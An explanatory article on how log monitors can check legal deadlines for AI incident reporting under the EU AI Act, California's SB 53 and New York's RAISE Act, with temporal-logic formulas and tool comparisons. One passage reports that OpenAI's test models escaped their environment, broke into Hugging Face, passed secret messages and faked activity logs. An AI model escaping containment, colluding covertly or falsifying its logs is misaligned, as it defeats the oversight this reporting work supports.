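A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. They must file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must keep the reports for at least five years and records of their safety work for ten, according to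 the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The required period for the logs of high-risk systems is much shorter, at six months.

The four-week rule renews itself with every update, and it is easy to get wrong. If the interval were [0,28d], each update would count as its own successor, because "eventually" includes the present time point. A company could then send a single update and stop. The interval has to exclude zero:

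□∀i.(((report(i) ∨ update(i)) ∧ ¬◆ resolve(i)) → ◇(0,28d] (update(i) ∨ resolve(i))).

The part with ◆ switches the rule off once the company has resolved the incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The urgent report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), so a mapping that recognises only reports to the Office of Emergency Services would miss some urgent reports. Outsiders would struggle to check either deadline because the act exempts the reports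 from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for reporting, which Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* compares with Europe's longer deadlines.

The table shows which of these deadlines a log could support.

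| Deadline | Trigger | Response | Bound | What a log would probably contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 38751, emergency area | Manufacturer receives a geofencing message | Direction to the fleet | 2 minutes | Both, if the message is electronic |
| Section 38751, information | Manufacturer receives a notice | Information for the official | 30 business days | Both dates, but not whether the information was complete |
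| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | Report to the regulator | 15, 10 or 2 days | The report |
| Draft guidance, deployer | Deployer identifies a serious incident | Message to the provider | 24 hours | The message |
| SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Report to the state or another authority | 15 days or 24 hours | The report |
| RAISE Act | Developer learns of an incident | Report to the state | 72 hours | The report |

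### When does a company become aware?

The log probably lacks the trigger in the last four rows, because awareness is a state of mind and people in a company can become aware at different times. A program may raise an alert one day, an engineer may open it the next, and a manager may agree a week later that it was serious. The Commission's draft explains at length which harms are serious but gives no test for which of these moments counts as awareness.

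The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 started the 72-hour clock when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, her announcement instead counted the 72 hours from the company's determination that an incident had occurred. Under the bill's original wording, an engineer's worried message might start the clock before the company made that determination. Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it, so the trigger in the formula must come from the amended statute.

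A monitor can still reach a verdict in many cases by bracketing the moment of awareness between two dates. Suppose the first alert came on 1 March and a manager confirmed the incident in writing on 9 March. If awareness came between the two, a report by 16 March was on time and a report after 24 March was late, whatever the exact date of awareness. For a report between those deadlines, the verdict is unknown.

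Of the two firm verdicts, the finding of lateness is safer. Written confirmation proves that the company knew by 9 March at the latest, so that finding is sound. The finding that a report was in time assumes that nobody knew before the first alert, and a telephone call in February would invalidate it. The method also favors companies that are slow to put things in writing.

The events of July 2026 show how far apart the candidate start dates can be. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Counted from 16 July, OpenAI took five days to go public. But according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the company acknowledged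 that it had detected irregular activity in May. A 15-day deadline counted from then would have expired by the middle of June, before the start of the period that outside investigators studied.

Irregular activity is not yet an incident, so May could well be too early. The investigators could not narrow the gap, because they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew and when.

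### An incident that started no clock

The date did not matter under SB 53 because, according to Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 (Mission Local). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites the same conclusion from Politico.

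The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine lists three types: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers in a trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a materialised catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mission Local also mentions dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only when it occurs outside an evaluation.

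Several facts about the July attack seem to fit. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But no injuries were reported, and the deception happened during an evaluation. Snow does not identify the missing element in the quoted testimony, but these two facts point to the most likely candidates.

For a monitor, the result is a formula that is true for an unhelpful reason. In

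□∀i.(critical(i) → ◇[0,15d] report(i))

the clock never starts if the log has no critical(i), so the formula holds however many agents escaped. A regulator who saw only the verdict could not distinguish a company that reported ten incidents promptly from one whose incidents never qualified. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised a similar difficulty at the August hearing. She noted that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A monitor should therefore report the number of triggers along with its verdict.

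The definition was a political choice. Legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes the July attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower scope, saying the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That argument has some merit because a regulator with thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one, but an attack by escaped agents on another company is not trivial.

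European law may give a different answer for the same event. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The counterargument is that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model that it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In the separate wiki case, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and the article concludes that such an incident has no obvious reporting deadline even under the code of practice.

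OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but has since asked California to extend it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. This kind of trigger is closer to what a machine can record. A log can show that a program in a test environment connected to an outside server, although a person would still have to judge whether the information accessible there was confidential.

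## When a finite log can settle the question

A log is finite even if it records every trigger and response, but the 30-second rule also covers calls that have not come in yet. A monitor must therefore determine what the entries so far prove about an unfinished run.

### Verdicts that later entries cannot change

Many monitors use a definition of the verdict that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart first proposed in *Monitoring of real-time properties* and presented again in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). A monitor may report that a rule is obeyed or broken only if that is true for every possible continuation of the log. If some continuations obey the rule and others break it, the verdict is unknown.

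When a rule has a time limit, the verdict also depends on the current time, which may be later than the last entry. Write *u* for the log so far, *t* for the current time and *w* for an infinite continuation that starts at *t*. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, in *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, follow the same approach and define the verdict on a formula φ as

- satisfied, if *u* followed by *w* is in L(φ) for every *w*;
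- violated, if *u* followed by *w* is in L(φ) for no *w*;
- unknown, otherwise.

The definition assumes that the monitor has a complete record of what happened before *t*. Gaps inside the log are a separate cause of unknown verdicts, and Basin and colleagues had to extend the definition to cover them.

Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead its users. Their example is a program that must not start a thread, a parallel strand of work, before it has finished initialising. If it finishes initialising first, it has kept the rule whatever it does later, and if it starts a thread first, it has broken the rule permanently. Until one of these happens, reporting "true" would hide the possibility of a later breach, and reporting "false" would be a false alarm.

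In the emergency-line log, each call has its own 30-second time limit. The table shows what a monitor with a clock could conclude at different times.

| Current time | c1 | c2 | c3 | Rule for all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:21 | satisfied | unknown | – | unknown |
| 09:00:40 | satisfied | unknown | – | unknown |
| 09:00:41 | satisfied | violated | – | violated |
| 09:01:50 | satisfied | violated | unknown | violated |

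The verdict on c2 is still unknown at 09:00:40 because an answer after exactly 30 seconds would be in time. One second later, c2 has missed its deadline. No later log entry can change that, so the rule for all calls is violated too.

A finite log can refute the rule for all calls but can never confirm it, because a later call could always go unanswered. If staff had answered c2 in time, the last entry in the right-hand column would be "unknown", and it would still be "unknown" after ten years in which the company answered every call in time.

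A rule about a limited period is different. The formula

□[0,24h](call → ◇[0,30s] answer)

covers only calls in the 24 hours after the first entry. Once that day is over and no caller from it is still waiting, the verdict is satisfied. The mere passage of time can bring this about. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, give the example of a rule that requires an event *a* within 10 time units and forbids an event *b* for 20. A log with *a* at time 3 and a harmless last entry at time 7 leaves the rule undecided at time 7. At time 22 the rule is satisfied, although nothing new has happened. An auditor who asks about one particular day can therefore get a firm yes, but one who asks whether the company obeys the rule in general cannot.

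The same paper adds to the unknown verdict the shortest time after which a firm verdict is possible. If c2 had been in time, this figure at 09:01:50 would be ten seconds, because nothing could break the rule before c3's deadline passed. A supervisor would gain nothing by checking the monitor again before then.

### Why a time limit makes breaches detectable

A property is *monitorable* if a monitor can always detect its violation, or always detect its satisfaction, without error and after finitely many events. Amara and colleagues split this into two requirements. A monitor is *sound* if it gives a firm verdict only when that verdict holds for every possible continuation of the events seen so far. It is *violation complete* if, on every run that violates the property, it reports the violation after finitely many events. A property is *violation monitorable* if it has a monitor that is both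 sound and violation complete, and *satisfaction monitorable* if it has a sound monitor that reports satisfaction after finitely many events on every run that satisfies the property.

The standard example of a property that is neither is "every request eventually gets a grant". The argument has six steps:

1. A sound monitor may report a violation only if no continuation obeys the rule.
2. Whatever the log contains, the run could continue with a grant for every waiting request and no further requests. This continuation obeys the rule.
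3. So a sound monitor can never report a violation.
4. A sound monitor may report satisfaction only if every continuation obeys the rule.
5. Whatever the log contains, the run could continue with a new request that never gets a grant. This continuation breaks the rule.
6. So a sound monitor can never report satisfaction.

A limit of 30 seconds makes step 2 false. Timestamps never decrease, so after 09:00:40 no continuation can contain a timely answer to c2, and the monitor can safely report the breach. The monitor can detect every breach of the rule this way, because each call has a deadline that eventually passes. Step 5 still holds, since a future caller may always go unanswered. Bounded response is therefore violation monitorable but not satisfaction monitorable.

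The limit also makes an "unknown" verdict more informative. With the 30-second rule, "unknown" means that every call whose 30 seconds have run out got its answer in time. Without the limit, the verdict would be unknown both for a company that answers every call at once and for one that has never answered any. The duty under Article 73 of the AI Act to complete an incomplete incident report has no such limit, so no finite log could show that a provider had broken it.

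Requirements that no monitor can judge are common. Bauer and colleagues tried to build monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of specifications used in real projects. For 43 of them (44 in another passage of the paper), the monitor could only ever answer "unknown". The formulas were in linear temporal logic, which cannot express a deadline in seconds, so any response requirement in the collection had to leave one out even if the engineers had one in mind.

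Some researchers use a weaker definition of monitorability. Grosen and colleagues (2025) call a property *strongly monitorable* if every log has at least one continuation that leads to a firm verdict, and *weakly monitorable* if a firm verdict is possible on at least one log. Even the strong version promises only that a verdict remains possible. Suppose that staff must answer each call within 30 seconds and afterwards file a report, with no deadline for the report:

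□(call → ◇[0,30s] (answer ∧ ◇ report)).

This property is strongly monitorable because any log could continue with a call that nobody answers, which would settle whether the property holds. But if staff answer promptly and never file a report, no monitor will ever detect the missing report. Amara and colleagues reject a formula of the same form for this reason. Their definition suits an auditor better because it guarantees that the monitor finds either every breach or every case of compliance.

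### Counting negations

Amara and colleagues proved that an MTL formula is violation monitorable if every "until" whose interval has no upper limit lies under an odd number of negations, a condition that can be checked mechanically. The "next" operator, which they write as a special kind of "until", is exempt because the next entry settles it.

Counting the negations matters because a finite log can confirm an "eventually" with no time limit, by containing the event, but can never refute it. Each negation swaps confirming and refuting, so after an odd number of negations, a finite log can refute the resulting claim but not confirm it.

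To apply the test, an engineer first rewrites the formula using only "not", "and" and "until". With ⊤ for "true", "eventually ψ" becomes ⊤ U ψ, and "always ψ" becomes ¬(⊤ U ¬ψ). "If call, then ψ" becomes ¬(call ∧ ¬ψ). Two negations in a row cancel, which leaves the count odd or even as before. The rule without a limit, □(call → ◇ answer), turns into

¬(⊤ U (call ∧ ¬(⊤ U answer))),

and the 30-second rule turns into

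¬(⊤ U (call ∧ ¬(⊤ U[0,30s] answer))).

| Rule | "Until" | Negations around it | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | outer | 1 | none | passes, odd |
| No limit | inner | 2 | none | fails, even |
| 30 seconds | outer | 1 | none | passes, odd |
| 30 seconds | inner | 2 | 30 s | passes, exempt |

The same count, with "even" in place of "odd", tests for satisfaction monitorability. Both rules fail this test because of the outer "until". If the outer "until" also has a time limit, as in the rule for a single day, every "until" is exempt and the formula is monitorable for both satisfaction and violation.

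A formula that fails the test may still be monitorable. One example is □(p ∨ ◇ false), which Bauer and colleagues discuss for another purpose. Because ◇ false can never be true, the formula means the same as □p, and a monitor can report a breach as soon as p fails. The formula still fails the test because ◇ false puts an unlimited "until" under two negations. An engineer whose formula fails should therefore look for a simpler equivalent before giving up. The theorem also covers only MTL without past operators, not the MFOTL formula with call identifiers. The argument about deadlines applies directly to that formula, call by call.

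Passing the test does not guarantee that a monitor will report a breach at the first possible moment. To do so every time, a monitor would have to recognise, before reading any entries, every formula that no execution can satisfy, and no program can do that for all of MTL. Amara and colleagues therefore let their monitors report late, as long as they report eventually. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* keeps the exact verdicts but uses a narrower logic, in which an interval cannot be a single instant. This logic allows "within 30 seconds" but not "after exactly 30 seconds".

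### How a monitor learns that time has passed

All these results assume *time divergence*, which means that a run's timestamps eventually pass any given time. Without this condition, an infinite run could stay short of a deadline forever. After the call at second 10, for example, a run might contain unrelated entries at seconds 39, 39.5, 39.75 and so on, each halving the distance to 40 without reaching it. The run breaks the rule because no answer ever comes, but at every entry staff still have time to answer, so a sound monitor would have to return "unknown" forever. Amara and colleagues exclude such runs by requiring time divergence.

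The assumption of time divergence can change a verdict. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* gives the example of a rule that a monitor should observe nothing after an hour. Under the assumption, an infinite run must contain entries later than that, so the verdict is "violated" before the first entry arrives. Without the assumption, the verdict stays unknown until an entry appears after the hour.

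A monitor driven only by log entries does not register the time that passes between them, so it can detect a missed deadline only when the next entry arrives. In the example, the deadline for c2 passes at 09:00:40, but the next entry is the late answer at 09:00:52, so the monitor detects the breach 12 seconds after the deadline. This delay has no upper limit. If c2 had been the last call of the night and nobody had answered it, the monitor would not have detected the breach until the next call was logged in the morning.

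An online monitor can consult a clock. An offline monitor has only the stored log, so it needs *heartbeats*, entries that the system writes at regular intervals to show that time has passed and logging still works. With a heartbeat every five seconds, the entry at 09:00:40 does not settle c2, because an answer with the same timestamp could still follow it, but the entry at 09:00:45 does. At this interval, the verdict comes at most five seconds after the deadline, as long as entries reach the monitor promptly and in order. This adds 17,280 entries a day, which is little for a telephone exchange but might be a burden if each of many thousand software agents wrote its own.

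Heartbeats also make real logs fit the theory, which assumes that entries never stop coming. A telephone system that receives no calls may otherwise write nothing for hours, but with a regular heartbeat it keeps adding entries for as long as it runs.

Each heartbeat adds a time point at which the monitor evaluates the formula. This is harmless for bounded response, because a heartbeat is neither a call nor an answer. But a rule that uses "next", such as one requiring the entry right after an alarm to be a shutdown, would fail if a heartbeat came between the two. The event mapping can remove heartbeats for such rules, as long as the monitor still receives their timestamps.

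### Calls still waiting when the log ends

The example log ends while c3 is still waiting. What we can conclude from the missing answer depends on why the log ends. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* describes offline monitoring as a setting in which the system has terminated and the log is the whole run. The run has no continuations, so even "every request eventually gets a grant" receives a firm verdict, and a request without a grant violates it. This reading is right for a software agent that has finished its task and shut down, but wrong for a telephone line that was still in service when somebody copied the log.

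For a system that is still running, "unknown" is the correct verdict on a pending trigger. A compliance rate has to put the trigger somewhere, though. Let *k* be the number of triggers with a timely response, *b* the number whose deadline passed without one, and *p* the number still pending. The rate is

- *k* / (*k* + *b* + *p*) if pending triggers count as broken;
- *k* / (*k* + *b*) if the calculation leaves them out;
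- (*k* + *p*) / (*k* + *b* + *p*) if they count as kept.

In the example, all three numbers are 1, so the company's rate is 33%, 50% or 67%. The true rate must lie between 33% and 67%, and the gap between these limits is the share of triggers that are pending.

This share is small if the bound is short compared with the log. A company with 10,000 emergency calls in a month gets one about every four minutes, and on an ordinary day probably no caller will be waiting when the month ends. The share can be large for legal reporting deadlines. Suppose a regulator examines 90 days in which a developer had twelve incidents, each with a 15-day reporting limit. Nine happened in the first 75 days, and the developer reported eight of them in time and one late. It has reported one of the three from the last 15 days, and the other two are pending.

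| Treatment | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pending incidents count as broken | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Pending incidents count as kept | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Leave out pending incidents | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Leave out all incidents from the last 15 days | 8 of 9 | 89% |

A developer with a target of 90% would meet it under two of these conventions and miss it under the other two.

Leaving out only the pending incidents favours the developer. An incident from the last 15 days can already count as a success if the report was quick, but it cannot yet count as a failure, because its deadline has not passed. The last row of the table removes this bias by judging only incidents whose full 15 days lie within the log, though this ignores the most recent ones. Counting pending incidents as broken penalises a developer for incidents that happened shortly before the cut-off. Counting them as kept is the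 easiest convention to abuse, because a company that chooses the cut-off can end the log just after a burst of calls, before any of them is late.

If the regulator can get a longer log, it does not need any of these conventions. It can count only the triggers from the period under review and keep checking for responses until the last deadline has passed. For the quarterly figures, this means waiting another 15 days. For c3, the log would have had to run just past 09:02:00.

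## How a monitor checks the property

A short program can compute these verdicts for the 30-second rule. It keeps a table of *open* calls, which have not yet received a response, and the deadline for each.

```
open ← empty table with columns (identifier, deadline)

for each log entry, in order of time:
    t ← timestamp of the entry
    for each row (c, deadline) in open with deadline < t:
        report c as violated and delete the row
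    if the entry is call(c):
        add the row (c, t + 30 s) to open
    if the entry is answer(c):
        delete all rows for c from open

at the end of the log:
    report every call still in open as unknown
```

On the example log it runs like this:

| Time | Entry | What the program does | Open calls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | call(c1) | adds c1 | c1 (until 09:00:30) |
| 09:00:10 | call(c2) | adds c2 | c1 (until 09:00:30), c2 (until 09:00:40) |
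| 09:00:21 | answer(c1) | deletes c1 | c2 (until 09:00:40) |
| 09:00:52 | answer(c2) | reports c2 as violated and deletes it | none |
| 09:01:30 | call(c3) | adds c3 | c3 (until 09:02:00) |
| 09:01:50 | end of log | reports c3 as unknown | c3 (until 09:02:00) |

At 09:00:52 the program checks the deadlines before it processes the answer. If it processed the answer first, it would delete the row for c2 and never report the breach. The comparison is "<" rather than "≤" because an answer after exactly 30 seconds is in time.

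The program deletes a row from the table only when an answer arrives by the deadline or any entry arrives after the deadline. After each entry, the table therefore contains exactly the calls whose verdict is still unknown. The program can treat duplicate entries like any others, since every call entry gets its own row and one answer deletes all the rows with its identifier. It can report c2 before 09:00:52 by also checking deadlines whenever a clock ticks or a heartbeat arrives.

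The program does little work per entry because every call has the same 30-second limit. Deadlines therefore pass in the order the calls arrived, and the program needs to check only the oldest row. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the limit depends on the kind of incident, so a later incident may have an earlier deadline. The program then has to keep its rows sorted by deadline.

### How much memory the table needs

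No row outlasts its deadline by more than the wait for the next entry, and no new triggers arrive during that wait. The table therefore never has more rows than the number of triggers that can arrive within the bound d. If at most r triggers arrive per second, that number is r × d, with d in seconds. For 100 triggers a second it comes to:

| Bound | Calculation | Most rows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 × 30 | 3,000 |
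| 2 minutes | 100 × 120 | 12,000 |
| 24 hours | 100 × 86,400 | 8.64 million |
| 15 days | 100 × 15 × 86,400 | 129.6 million |

With 8 bytes for the identifier and 8 for the deadline, 129.6 million rows take about 2.1 gigabytes, plus whatever the program needs to find a row quickly. An ordinary server can handle that. A rule that staff must review every alert from a large fleet of software agents within 15 days might cover 100 alerts a second, though no company has serious incidents at that rate.

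This is the worst case, in which no response comes before the last moment. The table's average size is the arrival rate times the average time a trigger stays open. If staff review an alert after an hour on average, the table has about 360,000 rows.

A monitor that has to catch every breach must keep its record of each open call. If it deleted the record and no answer ever came, nothing later in the log would reveal the breach. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, a survey by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, states more generally that, for formulas with variables, no monitoring algorithm can make its memory independent of the length of the log or of the rate of events.

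Monitoring takes a lot of memory only because the monitor must match answers to calls by identifier. To find a violation of the plain MTL formula □(call → ◇[0,30s] answer), which has no identifiers, a monitor needs to store only one number, the earliest open deadline, because the next answer counts for every waiting call.

A monitor that gives a separate verdict for every time point has to store more than one number, even without identifiers. Basin and colleagues describe two tools that limit the memory this takes. Aerial can report that the verdict for one time point will be the same as for an earlier one before it has computed either. If a hundred calls arrive in the same second, it has to track only one. Hydra reads a stored log in several places at once, with one position reading ahead for answers, so it can reread an entry instead of keeping it in memory.

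If calls have identifiers, a company can at least divide the table among several machines, because the row for one call never affects the row for another. The same survey describes a *slicing* framework that divides the work for more complicated formulas by sending each machine only the events that could matter for its share of the identifiers.

### Monitors that accept any formula

A program that keeps a table of open calls suits one kind of rule, so a company with fifty different rules would need fifty such programs, each with its own bugs. MonPoly, a tool that began at ETH Zurich, instead takes the rule as input and accepts rules written in a large part of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL).

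MonPoly searches for violations. It does not evaluate call(c) → ◇[0,30s] answer(c) but the negation,

call(c) ∧ ¬◇[0,30s] answer(c),

and outputs every value of c that makes this true. An engineer would type it as `call(c) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,30] answer(c)`, since the tool counts in seconds unless told otherwise.

MonPoly represents the formula as a tree with call(c) and answer(c) as its leaves. Working from the leaves upwards, it uses standard database operations to compute a table for each subformula, containing the values that make it true at a given time point. It evaluates "or" by merging two tables, and "and not", the operation needed here, by removing from the first table the rows that also appear in the second.

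The table for ◇[0,30s] answer(c) depends on later entries. MonPoly therefore delays the evaluation of a time point until it has read an entry from after the 30 seconds. On the example log, the tables look like this:

| Time point | call(c) | ◇[0,30s] answer(c) | Violations | Complete after the entry at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (09:00:00) | c1 | c1 | none | 09:00:52 |
| 2 (09:00:10) | c2 | c1 | c2 | 09:00:52 |
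| 3 (09:00:21) | none | c1 | none | 09:00:52 |
| 4 (09:00:52) | none | c2 | none | 09:01:30 |
| 5 (09:01:30) | c3 | not yet known | not yet known | – |

MonPoly can check each row without searching the log again. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) describes the original algorithm, which stores each answer with its distance from the time point under evaluation. For time point 1 it stores the pair (c1, 2), because the answer to c1 is two time points ahead. The pair becomes (c1, 1) for time point 2 and (c1, 0) for time point 3, after which the algorithm deletes it.

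The 2008 paper also proves a memory limit for formulas in general. If only a limited number of time points can share a timestamp, the stored data grows at most polynomially with the number of different values in the log so far. This limit is useful for a rule about a fixed set of employees. For the emergency line, r × d is a much better limit, because every call adds a new identifier to the log.

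MonPoly's default setting gives the wrong verdict on c3 at the end of a log. Basin and colleagues explain in their description of the tool that it adds an artificial last time point with the largest timestamp it can represent. This closes every window, so MonPoly would report c3 as a violation. If the telephone line is still in service, an auditor has to turn this setting off with the option `-nonewlastts`.

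Another difficulty is that every table must be finite. Suppose that the log also names the member of staff, m, who answers, so that the event is answer(m,c). The formula

call(c) ∧ ¬◇[0,30s] answer(m,c)

is true of an unanswered call for every conceivable m, and even of an answered call for everybody except the person who picked up. MonPoly rejects such a formula and names the part that causes the trouble. The engineer has to put the quantifier inside:

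call(c) ∧ ¬◇[0,30s] ∃m.answer(m,c).

MonPoly can also be slow to report a breach, because it uses the formula's intervals to work out how long to wait. For example, a single formula might require both an answer within 30 seconds and a written report within 15 days. If nobody answers, the breach is certain after 30 seconds, but MonPoly waits until the table for the written report is complete, which takes 15 days. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors do not always report a breach as early as possible, though they report every breach eventually. Writing the two requirements as separate formulas removes the delay. A newer tool, TimelyMon, may also remove it, because it gives verdicts out of order and can therefore report many breaches much earlier.

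### The same rule in the past tense

A formula that refers only to the past has a definite value as soon as an entry arrives, so the monitor never has to wait for a window to close. Some monitors accept no other kind. The 30-second rule looks forwards, but an engineer can describe its violations by looking backwards. The first formula is for late answers:

answer(c) ∧ ¬◆[0,30s] call(c).

It is true when staff answer call c and c did not arrive in the preceding 30 seconds. The second is for absent answers:

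¬answer(c) S(30s,∞) call(c).

This one is true when c arrived more than 30 seconds ago and nobody has answered it since.

To see each formula's result, suppose the example log continues with a heartbeat at 09:02:05, when c3 is still unanswered.

| Call | Late-answer formula | Absent-answer formula |
|---|---|---|
| c1, answered after 21 seconds | never true | never true |
| c2, answered after 42 seconds | true at 09:00:52 | never true |
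| c3, not answered | never true | true at 09:02:05 |

The late-answer formula cannot detect c3, because it can become true only at an answer and c3 has none. The absent-answer formula misses c2, because "since" requires ¬answer(c) to hold up to and including the current time point. At 09:00:21 the call was only 11 seconds old, and at the next entry, 09:00:52, the answer makes the left side false. A heartbeat at 09:00:45 would have let the formula detect the breach. Even with that heartbeat, the formula would have missed the breach if the answer had come at 09:00:43. A monitor therefore has to run both formulas, or combine them with "or".

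Even the combination differs from the original rule in a few cases. If the telephone system wrote call(c2) twice, at 09:00:10 and 09:00:12, the late-answer formula would not report an answer at 09:00:41, which is late only for the first entry. If the log begins while a caller is waiting, the answer appears without its call and the late-answer formula raises a false alarm.

The absent-answer formula also removes the limit on memory. It stays true for c3 at every later entry until somebody answers, so the monitor keeps reporting the same call and cannot delete its row. If callers who hang up leave no entry, the table grows for as long as the monitor runs. A finite interval such as (30s,60s] prevents this, provided the log has at least one entry in that interval.

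Finding past-only forms by hand is therefore error-prone, and there may be no general method for it. In 2008, Basin and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether MFOTL with only past operators can express everything it can with both past and bounded future operators.

In 2026, Chalupa and colleagues published an automatic procedure called *pastification* for a related logic. It first computes the formula's *horizon*, the furthest into the future that the formula refers to. In one of their examples, a signal must settle within 10 time units and then stay steady for 8, so the horizon is 18. The procedure then replaces the current time t with t minus the horizon throughout the formula. They prove that the new formula is true at a given time exactly when the original was true one horizon earlier.

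Applied to the emergency line, the monitor would check at each moment whether calls that arrived exactly 30 seconds earlier had been answered. At 09:00:40 it would look back to 09:00:10, find call(c2), and find no answer to c2 in the 30 seconds since. This takes only one formula, but the monitor must evaluate it at 09:00:40, when the example log has no entry. Chalupa and colleagues do not face this problem because their logic describes signals, such as speed or temperature, which have a value at every moment. Their procedure does not cover MFOTL or event logs, or produce the two formulas above.

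### What different tools offer

The table compares how several monitors would deal with c2.

| Tool | Rules it accepts | Result for c2 |
|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | MFOTL with bounded future operators, in a restricted form | The identifier c2 and the time of the call |
| VeriMon | Much the same, with some additional operators | The same, from an algorithm with a machine-checked proof |
| WhyMon | MFOTL with bounded future operators, but no comparison of two variables | The identifier with an explanation |
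| DejaVu | Past operators only, with no free variables | A breach, but no identifier |
| RTLola, TeSSLa | Equations over streams of data | Whatever the engineer defines, such as the wait of 42 seconds |
| Chip design by Hebballi and colleagues | MTL with bounds of up to 256 steps | No breach, because the answer to c1 counts for c2 |

VeriMon was built because monitors can have bugs. MonPoly's developers found and fixed various errors in its code over the years. For VeriMon, they used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm gives the correct output under the definition of MFOTL. Isabelle then generated VeriMon's code from the verified description. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) reports that a comparison on random inputs revealed several errors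 in faster, unverified tools.

The proof does not cover the code that reads formulas and logs, which VeriMon takes from MonPoly, so a misread timestamp could still produce a wrong verdict. VeriMon is also often slower than related unverified monitors. A company might reasonably use MonPoly for daily checks and VeriMon for disputed logs.

Lima and colleagues designed WhyMon to output a proof with every verdict, so that the person who receives the verdict can see where it came from. For c2 the proof would rest on three facts: time point 2 contains call(c2), time point 2 does not contain answer(c2), and neither does time point 3, the only other time point in the 30 seconds. A company that contests the verdict can look these facts up in the log. A program verified in Isabelle can check proofs that are too long to read. The proofs also help to find mistakes in the formula, for instance when they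 show that a rule is true only because its trigger never occurred.

DejaVu needs the past forms, which are easy to get wrong. It stores sets of values as *binary decision diagrams*, compact graphs of yes-or-no tests on a value's bits. Since its formulas have no free variables, the result for each time point is only true or false, so an auditor has to go back to the log to find which call was late.

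RTLola and TeSSLa are stream languages, not logics in the same sense. An engineer writes equations that compute new streams of values from incoming ones, such as each caller's waiting time or the longest wait of the day. This suits a company that wants measurements as well as verdicts, but the engineer has to define how calls and answers are matched instead of getting the matching from a quantifier. TeSSLa can also show all the intermediate streams, which helps trace an unexpected result.

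Hardware monitors are for systems that produce events faster than software can read them. Hebballi and colleagues designed a circuit that could sit on the same chip as the processor it monitors. Engineers can reprogram it with a new formula after manufacture. In simulation it read 1.25 billion events a second and took up 0.55 square millimetres.

For "eventually", the circuit keeps a queue with one cell per time step, and each new cell starts as "maybe". When the response arrives, every "maybe" cell within the interval becomes true. A cell that is still "maybe" at the end of the interval becomes false. The queue works like the table of open calls, but it has one row per time step instead of one per call, so its size depends only on the bound. With one-second steps, 256 steps are enough for the 30-second rule and the two-minute rule on geofencing messages. A 15-day bound would need 1,296,000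 steps.

### Warnings and enforcement

The deadlines in the table of open calls also make early warnings simple, but it is harder to choose how long before a deadline to alert a supervisor. An alert after 20 seconds would have come at 09:00:20 for c1, one second before staff answered it anyway, and at 09:00:30 for c2, with ten seconds to spare. An alert after 25 seconds would have avoided the needless alert for c1 but left only five seconds to find somebody for c2, and either alert is useful only if somebody is free to act on it. To find out how many needless alerts the 20-second setting would produce, a company can count the calls in its old logs that reached 20 seconds and were then answered in time.

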